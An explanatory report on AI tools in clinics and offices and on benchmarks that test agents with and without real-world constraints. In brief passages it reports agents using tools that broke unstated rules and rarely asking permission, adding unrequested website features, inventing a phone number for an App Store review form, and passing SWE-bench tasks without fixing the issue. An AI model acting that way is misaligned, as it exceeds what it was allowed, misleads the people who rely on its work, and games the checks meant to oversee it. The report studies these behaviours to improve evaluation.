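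The tool helped much less in its first month. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance, and officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as officers without it, whose alerts the system recorded but did not show. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers and showed each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20% among officers with the tool, and stayed at 40% among those without it. Penda also made the tool faster during that first month, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop.

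OpenAI paid for this study, selected the doctors who rated the records, took part in the analysis and supplied several authors. The doctors didn't know which officers had the tool, which limits how far OpenAI's role could have tilted the ratings. A bigger worry is that the doctors judged the written record. An officer who asks about an allergy but doesn't write down the answer looks careless, and a tool that reads notes encourages fuller notes. History-taking errors fell by 32%, more than any other kind. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those seen by officers with the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

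### From better notes to healthier patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which began four days after the first study ended and used patients' health as its main measure. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. A treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication.

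Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI Consult and 2.0% in the group without it. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with no effect.

The records did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, a panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Patients' health may not have improved as much because only about 2% of patients in each group counted as failures, so better care could not lower the number by much. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. That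 would be 2,000 fewer over the 400,000 visits Penda handles in a year, but a trial of this size could not distinguish such an effect from zero.

A rare success would hardly change these figures. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one of the officers, Njeri, heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

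The second trial may also understate the tool's effect, because some officers in its comparison group may have already learned from the tool during the first study. Officers with AI Consult in that study had begun to make fewer of the mistakes that set off red alerts, even before an alert appeared.

Officers, like Bean and colleagues' participants, often didn't act on good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and disregarded the rest. Nobody in this trial gave them extra encouragement to use the tool. A newer model could notice problems that GPT-4o missed, but better advice will do limited good while officers fully follow only a fifth of it.

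Still, the clinics kept some of the benefit that members of the public lost, even with the same model. The officers' training must explain part of this, since they know which symptoms to look for and can judge a suggestion. The tool's design probably explains another part. Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide what to tell the model and then what to make of several suggestions. An officer's notes already contain examination findings, and the tool reads them automatically, so briefing it takes almost no time. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

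## Office writing in laboratory exercises and in workplace trials

The AI tool in the Kenyan clinics read notes that officers were writing anyway, so nobody had to explain the case to it. An AI tool usually needs more explanation to write an office document, because a good report depends on who will read it and what the company has already decided. The best-known experiment on office writing used documents that required almost no explanation of this kind.

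### Twenty-minute documents

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks meant to take 20 to 30 minutes and typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. After the first task, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to make a similar effort. Three professionals from the same occupation, who did not know which writers had ChatGPT, graded each document on a seven-point scale.

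On the second task, the comparison group took 27 minutes and the group given ChatGPT took about 17, a cut of 40%. The average grade rose from 3.8 to 4.5. Some of the comparison group used ChatGPT anyway, and a fifth of the group given it did not use it, so the effect of using it was probably larger.

Participants who used ChatGPT added very little to its text. A third said they submitted it unedited. Those who said they edited it spent only 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting it in, and longer editing did not bring higher grades. Graders marked raw ChatGPT text as highly as the documents these participants submitted.

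Noy and Zhang explain that this worked so well because the tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, with no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. They considered requiring accurate facts, but expected that this would either make the tasks feel artificial or make grading too expensive. A short prompt described the whole job, so participants could brief the model by pasting in a paragraph, and they had almost nothing to check.

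Two weeks after the experiment, Noy and Zhang asked participants about their real jobs. Those who used ChatGPT at work rated its usefulness 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of those who did not use it said it was no help in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their company or customers. Even so, after two months 42% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. Noy and Zhang guessed that the effect in the wider economy would be "somewhat lower" than in their experiment.

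### Trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot puts a language model inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It can search the user's emails and files, so it has some of the context that ChatGPT lacked in 2023.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a three-month trial with 20,000 civil servants in 12 UK organisations. Two of those organisations also published their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade published *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), and the Department for Work and Pensions published *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the only randomised trial of the four. It ran for six months at each of 66 large companies and compared 7,137 workers, half of whom received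 Copilot.

| Evaluation | How it measured time | Comparison group | Time saved | Quality | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Self-reported | None | 26 minutes a day | Users' opinions | Not measured |
| Department for Business and Trade | Self-reported diaries, plus 11 timed sessions | Five non-users, in the timed sessions | From 1.3 hours per draft to −0.6 per scheduling task | Better on two of four timed tasks | No robust evidence of a gain |
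| Department for Work and Pensions | Self-reported | Non-users, not random | 19 minutes a day | Users rated their own work higher | Not measured |
| Dillon and colleagues | Usage logs | Random | 1.3 hours of email a week | Not observed | No clear change in finished documents |

The figure of 26 minutes comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Staff chose a range for the time Copilot saved them on an average day, and the Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints. It calculated that this would come to 13 days a year. Microsoft's *What happens when you give 20000 people Copilot* equated the savings with giving 1,130 civil servants a full year back every year. That seems to assume that all 20,000 licence holders saved 13 days, but only 7,115 answered the survey. Just 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of all licence holders did not use it in a given month,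 so keen users were probably more likely to answer. If non-respondents saved nothing, the average would be about nine minutes. That is too low, but the survey data are not enough to tell by how much.

The Department for Business and Trade asked staff to record every task they did with Copilot for a week, how long it took, and how long they guessed it would have taken otherwise. It then counted the time spent on a task as lost if the person had not used the result, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This is somewhat harsh, since an extra task may be worth something. The adjustment changed image generation from a saving of 1.5 hours per task to a loss of half an hour, and reduced the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. The adjusted savings average about 26 minutes per task, and people recorded just under five tasks a week, which makes roughly 24 minutes a day. This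 is close to the cross-government figure, but both depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

To check those guesses, the department watched 11 people do short invented tasks, six with Copilot and five without. It had an analyst mark the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
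|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each average covers only two or three people, so the table is weak evidence. Even so, the department's conclusion that the sessions broadly confirmed the diaries is generous. The diaries showed that Copilot saved time on data analysis, but in the timed sessions its users were slower and less accurate at it. They finished the slides almost eight minutes faster, but somebody would have had to correct them. Current models handle spreadsheets and slides much better than Copilot did then, so the errors themselves matter less today than the finding that people can save time and still produce something nobody can use.

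The Department for Work and Pensions added a comparison group of 2,535 staff without Copilot and, after adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. It could not rule out that volunteers and staff nominated by their peers differed from the others in ways the survey missed.

Dillon and colleagues avoided both problems by assigning licences at random and taking their measurements from Microsoft's logs. Before the trial, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Those who received Copilot spent 1.3 hours less, and those who used it in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 hours less, a 31% cut. The larger estimate is based on the assumption that only regular users saved time, so it is too high if occasional users did too. Regular users still replied to about as many email conversations as before.

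Neither meetings, where Copilot was used most, nor the number of finished documents changed comparably. Regular Word users had finished 0.76 documents a week, and regular Copilot users finished an estimated 0.065 more, with a range from about 4% fewer to 21% more. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful gain in output, but it found no sign of the large change that a 40% cut in writing time might suggest.

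### Where the minutes go

This is partly because writing takes up little of the week. Dillon and colleagues' regular Word users had spent about 1.6 hours a week in the program. If Copilot had cut that by 40%, as ChatGPT did in the experiment, they would have saved about 39 minutes a week. People also write in other programs, but not every kind of writing benefits. Staff in legal and policy roles at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot less suitable because, as one said of legal text, "it's important that every word is right". The tasks that benefit can also differ between colleagues. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) found in a randomised experiment that AI design tools saved product managers time on simpler tasks, but saved designers time only on the most complex one.

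Checking the output uses up some of the time saved. In the department's diaries, people spent more time checking in 30% of the cases where they used Copilot to make slides, but less time in 51% of the cases where they used it to write an email. Noy and Zhang's participants could skip this work because errors in their press releases would not have embarrassed anyone.

Most of the time between starting and finishing a document is also not spent writing. In Dillon and colleagues' logs, an average document took almost eight days to finish, so saving ten minutes of typing would shorten that by less than a thousandth. They remark that the time savings on documents were far smaller than Noy and Zhang's, but Noy and Zhang measured minutes of work, while the logs include nights and weekends when the draft sat waiting. Documents that coworkers also edited took 12 days on average, and regular Copilot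 users finished them about three days sooner. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have helped them keep up with other people's edits.

Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains why email changed and meetings did not. Workers can change how they read email without asking anyone, but they cannot shorten a meeting alone. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same trial, suggests that good automatic notes may also make meetings more useful, so people move more work into them. As many companies had significantly longer meeting times among Copilot users as had shorter ones.

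People also spend the saved time on things that employers don't count. About a quarter of the time that regular users saved on email was outside working hours. Some civil servants used the time for strategic work or training, and others for a lunchtime walk. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people spent the time they saved. The Department for Business and Trade collected little data on productivity and found no robust evidence that it had risen. Non-users there had not noticed any improvement in their colleagues' work.

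Some of the work moves to someone else. Suppose Copilot saves a manager ten minutes on a report but makes it two pages longer, and six colleagues each spend two extra minutes reading it. The office has lost two minutes, though the manager truthfully reports saving ten. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use agents, notes that the engineers' reported savings leave out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

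Time saved should turn into output more easily where the next task is already waiting, as in a call centre. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites an average productivity gain of 15% among customer-support workers. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that AI made customer service faster and raised customers' ratings overall, but barely changed how many problems staff resolved. Ratings rose for the weaker staff and fell for the best.

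### Office agents in 2026

In these trials, Copilot mostly drafted and summarised on request. An agent can carry out a whole piece of work, so it might shorten parts of the job that Copilot did not affect.

The largest reported saving comes from Perplexity, a company that sells an AI search tool and an agent called Computer. Antoine Buteau's *Agents change work by lowering the cost of execution* summarises a study of the company's usage data from February to May 2026. The study matched 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user gave both products nearly the same request. On average, the agent worked alone for 26 minutes and the search tool for 33 seconds. The researchers estimated that a person would need 269 minutes to complete the full task with the search tool, and 36 minutes to delegate it to the agent and review the result.

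Nobody timed anyone doing the work by hand. Some of the requests may also have been what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick, and those did not shorten anyone's working day by 233 minutes.

Other figures from 2026 measure activity. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year, with the fastest growth outside software development. At OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June as in the previous November. An agent may generate thousands of words to produce a two-line answer, so token counts show how much people delegate but little about what they finish.

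*Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) used Microsoft 365 logs from several large companies, without random assignment. Among people who used the AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, actions in programs such as Word rose by 21.2% and actions in communication programs by 7.1%. More actions in Word could mean more finished documents or more revisions of the same ones.

The evidence on office agents so far resembles the earlier evidence on Copilot, with large savings per task and almost no data on finished work. Agents may well be raising output more than anyone has measured. In programming, where researchers can count releases, agents increased the number of releases, though by much less than they increased the amount of code. A Harvard Business School trial planned for February 2026, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, would compare standard Copilot with a centrally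 built agent and with agents built using local knowledge. Its registration describes the design but includes no results.

### How pilots can understate a tool

Most pilots are short. Microsoft says people can take up to 11 weeks to start forming a habit of using AI. The cross-government trial lasted 13 weeks, but some staff received their licences only at the end of the first month, so they had about nine weeks, and the Christmas holidays interrupted the last few. Some may also have seen little point in learning a tool they were about to lose. Microsoft has an obvious interest in attributing poor results to short trials, but the problem is real. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 17-day randomised trial of an agent at Alibaba. The company gave the system to all workers the next day, which prevented a longer comparison.

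Support for workers also varies. In Dillon and colleagues' trial, workers used Copilot in an average of 6.3% of weeks at one company and 75% at another. The company a person worked for predicted use better than their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents. This suggests that training or management mattered, though the researchers could not observe either. At the Department for Business and Trade, the official training made little difference to how satisfied people were with Copilot. People who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied, though this may be because keen users are more likely to teach themselves.

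The measured effect can also shrink when the comparison group has access to AI tools. In Dillon and colleagues' trial, some comparison workers obtained Copilot licences, and others could have been using ChatGPT.

The biggest handicap may be that everything around the worker stayed the same. The median worker with Copilot had one close colleague who also had it. Teams with more licences seemed to finish shared documents faster still, but the difference could be due to chance. Even in those teams, only 37% of colleagues had Copilot on average. Few companies in 2023 had plans for redistributing work around such a tool, and a pilot with 300 licences gives a company little reason to make one. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a field experiment due to run until February 2027, will compare individuals and teams, each with and without AI.

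## How to test the same task with and without its real constraints

Noy and Zhang's experiment and the Copilot trials differ in much more than their constraints. The same is true of the toy web server and METR's open-source projects, and of GDPval and the RLI, so nobody can tell how much of each gap in results the constraints caused. A test that isolates the effect of the constraints has to use the same job, model, scaffold and panel of judges with and without them.

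Several experiments from 2026 do part of this. Most take a task with a complete brief, remove some details, and grade the results against the original brief.

### Taking details out of a fixed task

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, into seven versions each. One version has a full brief, and in the other six the goal, the working information or the rules are vague or missing. One task asks for the exact number of lines in a file. The version with a vague goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal names the file but not what to produce. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs.

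| Version of the brief | Finished the work | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Working information vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Working information missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

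Agents finished the work as often without the rules as with the complete brief, but no run without the rules both finished and followed them. Anyone who checked only the finished files would have seen no difference between the two versions.

The zero partly reflects the design. An agent can't deliberately follow a rule it has no way of knowing, and the researchers had supplied tools that broke the rules. The figure shows how much it helps to write a rule down, but it is weak evidence of how careless the agents were.

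Huang and colleagues also left the agents' questions unanswered, so a run that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they credited each run that asked a question with the same agent's success rate on the complete brief. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but would reach only 3.2% when the rules were missing, because agents rarely asked what they were allowed to do.

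Pu and colleagues, whose agents could question a simulated user, noticed that vague information can be harder for an agent than missing information. An agent told to use "the file" often confidently picks one, whereas an agent told nothing may notice the gap and ask. Huang and colleagues found lower success with missing information than with vague information. The two findings are compatible because noticing a gap only helps an agent that gets an answer. In Huang and colleagues' estimate that gives credit for asking, agents do better with a missing goal (36.6%) than with a vague one (31.6%).

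Removing a detail can also change the task itself. If a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, an agent that lists every user has followed the request, and marking its answer as a failure would be wrong. Pu and colleagues found 18 such cases among 233 shortened tasks from one benchmark and dropped them.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (*InteractWeb-Bench*, 2026) ran this kind of experiment on website building. They took 101 website descriptions and had a model play four kinds of client for each. One client gave hardly any details, one buried them in chatter, one talked about moods instead of page elements, and one contradicted itself. The agent could question the client, build the site, inspect it in a browser and submit it.

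The best of the nine models, Qwen3.6-Plus, met 38.8% of the requirements, weighted by difficulty. It met 53.7% for the chatty client and 26.5% for the terse one, so it handled irrelevant information far better than missing information. It could have asked for the missing details, but it did so only about once per hundred tasks. On 62.4% of tasks, it added things to the site that nobody had requested. The nine models included none from Anthropic and only older or smaller ones from OpenAI and Google, so the best current agents probably do better.

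Missing details are one of several things that make a test easier than a job. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 437 tasks in data analysis, web research and the use of online tools, written without the usual simplifications. Agents have to clean messy data, find the right tools themselves, and answer questions from people who misremember what they are looking for. For some of the tasks, the researchers then put one simplification back and compared success rates with and without it.

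| Simplification | GPT-5 with it | GPT-5 without it | Gemini 2.5 Pro with it | Gemini 2.5 Pro without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key information is in the prompt, not in a file | 62% | 50% | 33% | 19% |
| The necessary tools are supplied | 54% | 47% | 33% | 27% |
| The question contains no false memories | 48% | 41% | 28% | 25% |

Each simplification raised the score of GPT-5, now more than a year old, by 7 to 12 points. The samples seem to have been small. The figures in the bottom row are consistent with 36 tasks run three times each, which would make the drop eight runs out of 108 for GPT-5 and three for Gemini. Xi and colleagues also tested each simplification on a different set of tasks, so their figures can't show the effect of removing all three together. If the effects multiplied, GPT-5 would keep about 59% of its simplified score.

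These experiments all change what the agent knows or has to find, but they keep the requirements fixed. A demonstration and a commissioned website also differ in their requirements.

### One website in five steps

A tester asks one model for the same landing page for the water bottle under five sets of conditions, starting a new conversation for each attempt so that nothing carries over.

1. **The bare prompt.** The model receives only "make a landing page for a smart water bottle". The judges accept any page that they would be happy to publish for an invented product.
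2. **Company facts.** The brief adds the real bottle's specification, price, photographs and logo. The judges now reject a page that gets any of them wrong.
3. **The existing site.** The page has to load in the company's content system, use the permitted page blocks and leave the rest of the site working.
4. **Legal and accessibility checks.** A lawyer reads the health claims and the privacy notice, and a specialist tries to buy a bottle with a screen reader.
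5. **The client.** The head of marketing answers questions, looks at drafts and may reject the page, for instance because it is too jokey.

Each step changes two things at once. Step 2 gives the judges new reasons to reject a page and gives the model the facts it needs to satisfy them. The tester can separate these effects by having the judges grade the step 1 pages again, as pages for the real company. Suppose the judges accept 95% of the step 1 pages for an invented bottle, 5% of the same pages for the real one, and 70% of the step 2 pages. The new requirements then lower the acceptance rate by 90 percentage points, and the facts raise it by 65. The audience of a demonstration sees the 95% rate. An employee who types the same nine words at work gets the 5% rate, and a colleague who first spends a morning collecting the facts gets the 70% rate.

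The client in step 5 can also make the task harder, by rejecting a page that everyone else likes, or easier, by explaining what she wants. The tester therefore needs two versions of this step, one in which she only accepts or rejects the page and one in which she also answers questions and comments on drafts. She may well accept more pages in the second version.

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much step 3 might lower scores. In it, 14 models built 32 web applications through ten successive requests each. After every request, an agent in a browser tested whether the new feature worked, whether it worked together with an earlier one, and whether an earlier feature was working. For the eight models compared in detail, the average scores were 0.55 for new features alone, 0.51 for combinations and 0.58 for earlier features. The drop from new features alone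 to combinations is small, but it occurred in all eight models. The models were extending applications they had built themselves, and a company's site that other people built years ago is probably harder to extend.

The order of the steps affects how large each drop looks. Suppose the acceptance rate starts at 80%, and the content system and the legal checks each halve it. Whichever comes first lowers the rate by 40 percentage points, and the other lowers it by 20. It is therefore better to report the share of acceptable pages that remain acceptable after each step. The tester can also run the complete version with one constraint removed, much as Xi and colleagues did with their simplifications.

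Chance is a bigger problem. The tester needs about 95 pages at each step to tell an acceptance rate of 60% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence. But 95 pages for one bottle company would be evidence about that company only, so it would be better to make three or four pages for each of thirty companies and take every company through all five steps.

Acceptance rates alone don't show whether the model saves time, so the tester should also record the hours of briefing, checking and repair at every step, counting the morning spent collecting facts as briefing. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) found large gaps in how the benchmarks that AI companies commonly cite measure the time or effort a model saves. The tester should also add the cost of running the model, which can matter as much as the score. In Nukrai and colleagues' test, Claude Fable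 5 and Kimi K3 were too close to rank, but an application cost $14.40 with Fable 5 and $4.17 with Kimi K3.

Professional web designers should make the same pages for the same client, with the same records. If their acceptance rate also falls from 95% to 60%, much of the model's fall is due to a demanding client. Designers remember earlier versions of a job, so each should do at most one step for the same company.

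### Keeping the comparison fair

The designers' pages also show how often the judges reject good human work, so the tester can correct for that, as METR did with its maintainers. The judges must not know who made each page, and there should be several judges. In *InteractWeb-Bench*, human experts agreed only moderately when rating how websites looked, with a rank correlation of 0.57 (1 would mean identical rankings).

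Automated judges are cheaper, but they are likely to have the same weakness here as on the RLI. When Nukrai and colleagues replaced their judge with models from three other companies, at most three of 28 pairs of models changed order, and those pairs had nearly equal scores. But the scores shifted with the judge, which matters more here because the test is meant to measure how many pages a company would accept.

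Testers have to count every attempt. With an incomplete brief, agents in Huang and colleagues' Codex scaffold succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1% of tasks, compared with 28.1% for a scaffold called NullClaw. But NullClaw agents succeeded on all three attempts more often, on 12.1% of tasks compared with 9.7%. A tester who kept only the best attempt would choose Codex, even though a company that needs reliable pages might prefer NullClaw.

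No single scaffold is strong for every model, so it is hard to rule out that a test understates what a model can do. Switching from the OpenClaw scaffold to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The tester should therefore use practice jobs to choose the best scaffold for each model before the test begins. The ranking of models can also change from step to step. GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller relative GPT-5.6 Luna led the five models when the brief was complete but came fourth and fifth when it was incomplete.

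The test must also let the agent revise its work, as a designer would. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents vague requests for websites and checked the results against detailed specifications that the agents never saw. After each round, a simulated user described what had failed. GPT-5.4 passed 56.6% of the checks on its first attempt, 82.1% after one revision and 90.1% after two, so a test of first drafts would have understated its final score by 33.5 points. Even after two revisions, it passed every check in only 52% of projects. The simulated user had the results of a full set of tests, so its feedback was more thorough than most clients would give. In a test with a real client, the hours the client spends on comments should count as checking time.

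The result also depends on how available the client seems. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and access to the user raised its average score by 25.6 points. When they told it the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions, and access raised its score by 16.7 points. The model should receive the same description of the client in every attempt, and the description should be true.

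Automatic checks need reviewing too, as the audits of SWE-bench showed. In *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of programs that run on servers, a reviewing agent threw out 113 proposed tests, mostly because they demanded something the written specification did not support. Tests can also be too lax. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the issue. For the bottle company, a lawyer and a web editor could read the checks before the test and strike out any they would not enforce on a human designer.

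### What realism costs

Judging the pages takes much more work than making them. With 95 pages at each of five steps, three judges per page, and the 11.4 minutes that RLI graders spent on a comparison, judging would take about 270 hours. The lawyer, the designers and the head of marketing would need many more hours.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, tested an agent against a real approver by having it build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, where Apple reviews every submission. The app is now available there. The agent needed only one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where some login details were, but it also made up a phone number for the review form. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building the app and the rest to repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

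Kapoor and colleagues support tests of this kind but list their weaknesses. Nobody can repeat a run under the same conditions, because the internet changes and may soon contain an account of how an earlier agent did the task. With so few runs, luck can outweigh the differences between models. An expert has to judge the result, and when people help the agent past an obstacle, it is harder to tell how much the agent did on its own. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs, a record of every intervention, published logs and full cost reporting.

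A company's most informative test may be one that includes its price list, legal advice and customers' health data. Publishing the logs of such a test is awkward, but outsiders can't check the result without seeing the brief. Nukrai and colleagues avoided this problem by filling their applications with fictional data.

Cost and convenience also influence which jobs researchers test. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to a US government list of occupations. The model agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. About 88% of management work and 70% of legal work happens on computers, but these fields account for only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark tasks. The tasks rarely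 involve working with other people, which is part of most jobs.

The researchers attribute this to convenience, because benchmark makers favour work that is easy to describe and check. A brief for that kind of work can also come closest to including everything that matters. A stepwise test would probably reveal more in management or law, where approval and unwritten requirements play a larger part, but it would also be harder to run there.

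Invented tasks are better for some purposes. *WebForge* (2026) presents realism, repeatability and scale as goals that tests of web-browsing agents struggle to combine, and uses generated websites that run without outside services. Every model is then tested on the same site, which no real shop could guarantee. Invented tasks are also better when a mistake could hurt somebody, as in a first test of medical advice, or when the tester wants to change one detail and keep the rest the same.

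Testing on an invented task first can also save money. If a model can't make an acceptable page from a complete four-page brief for an invented company, there is little point in asking the head of marketing for her time.

Invented tasks can be tightly specified. A tester can give an invented company a price list, a strict content system, a privacy lawyer and a marketing head who rejects jokes, then publish all of it for others to check. The files will probably be tidier than a real company's, and in the pharmaceutical company's case tidier files made agents look several points better. The bottle company could run the same five steps privately on its own site and see how much the two sets of results differ.
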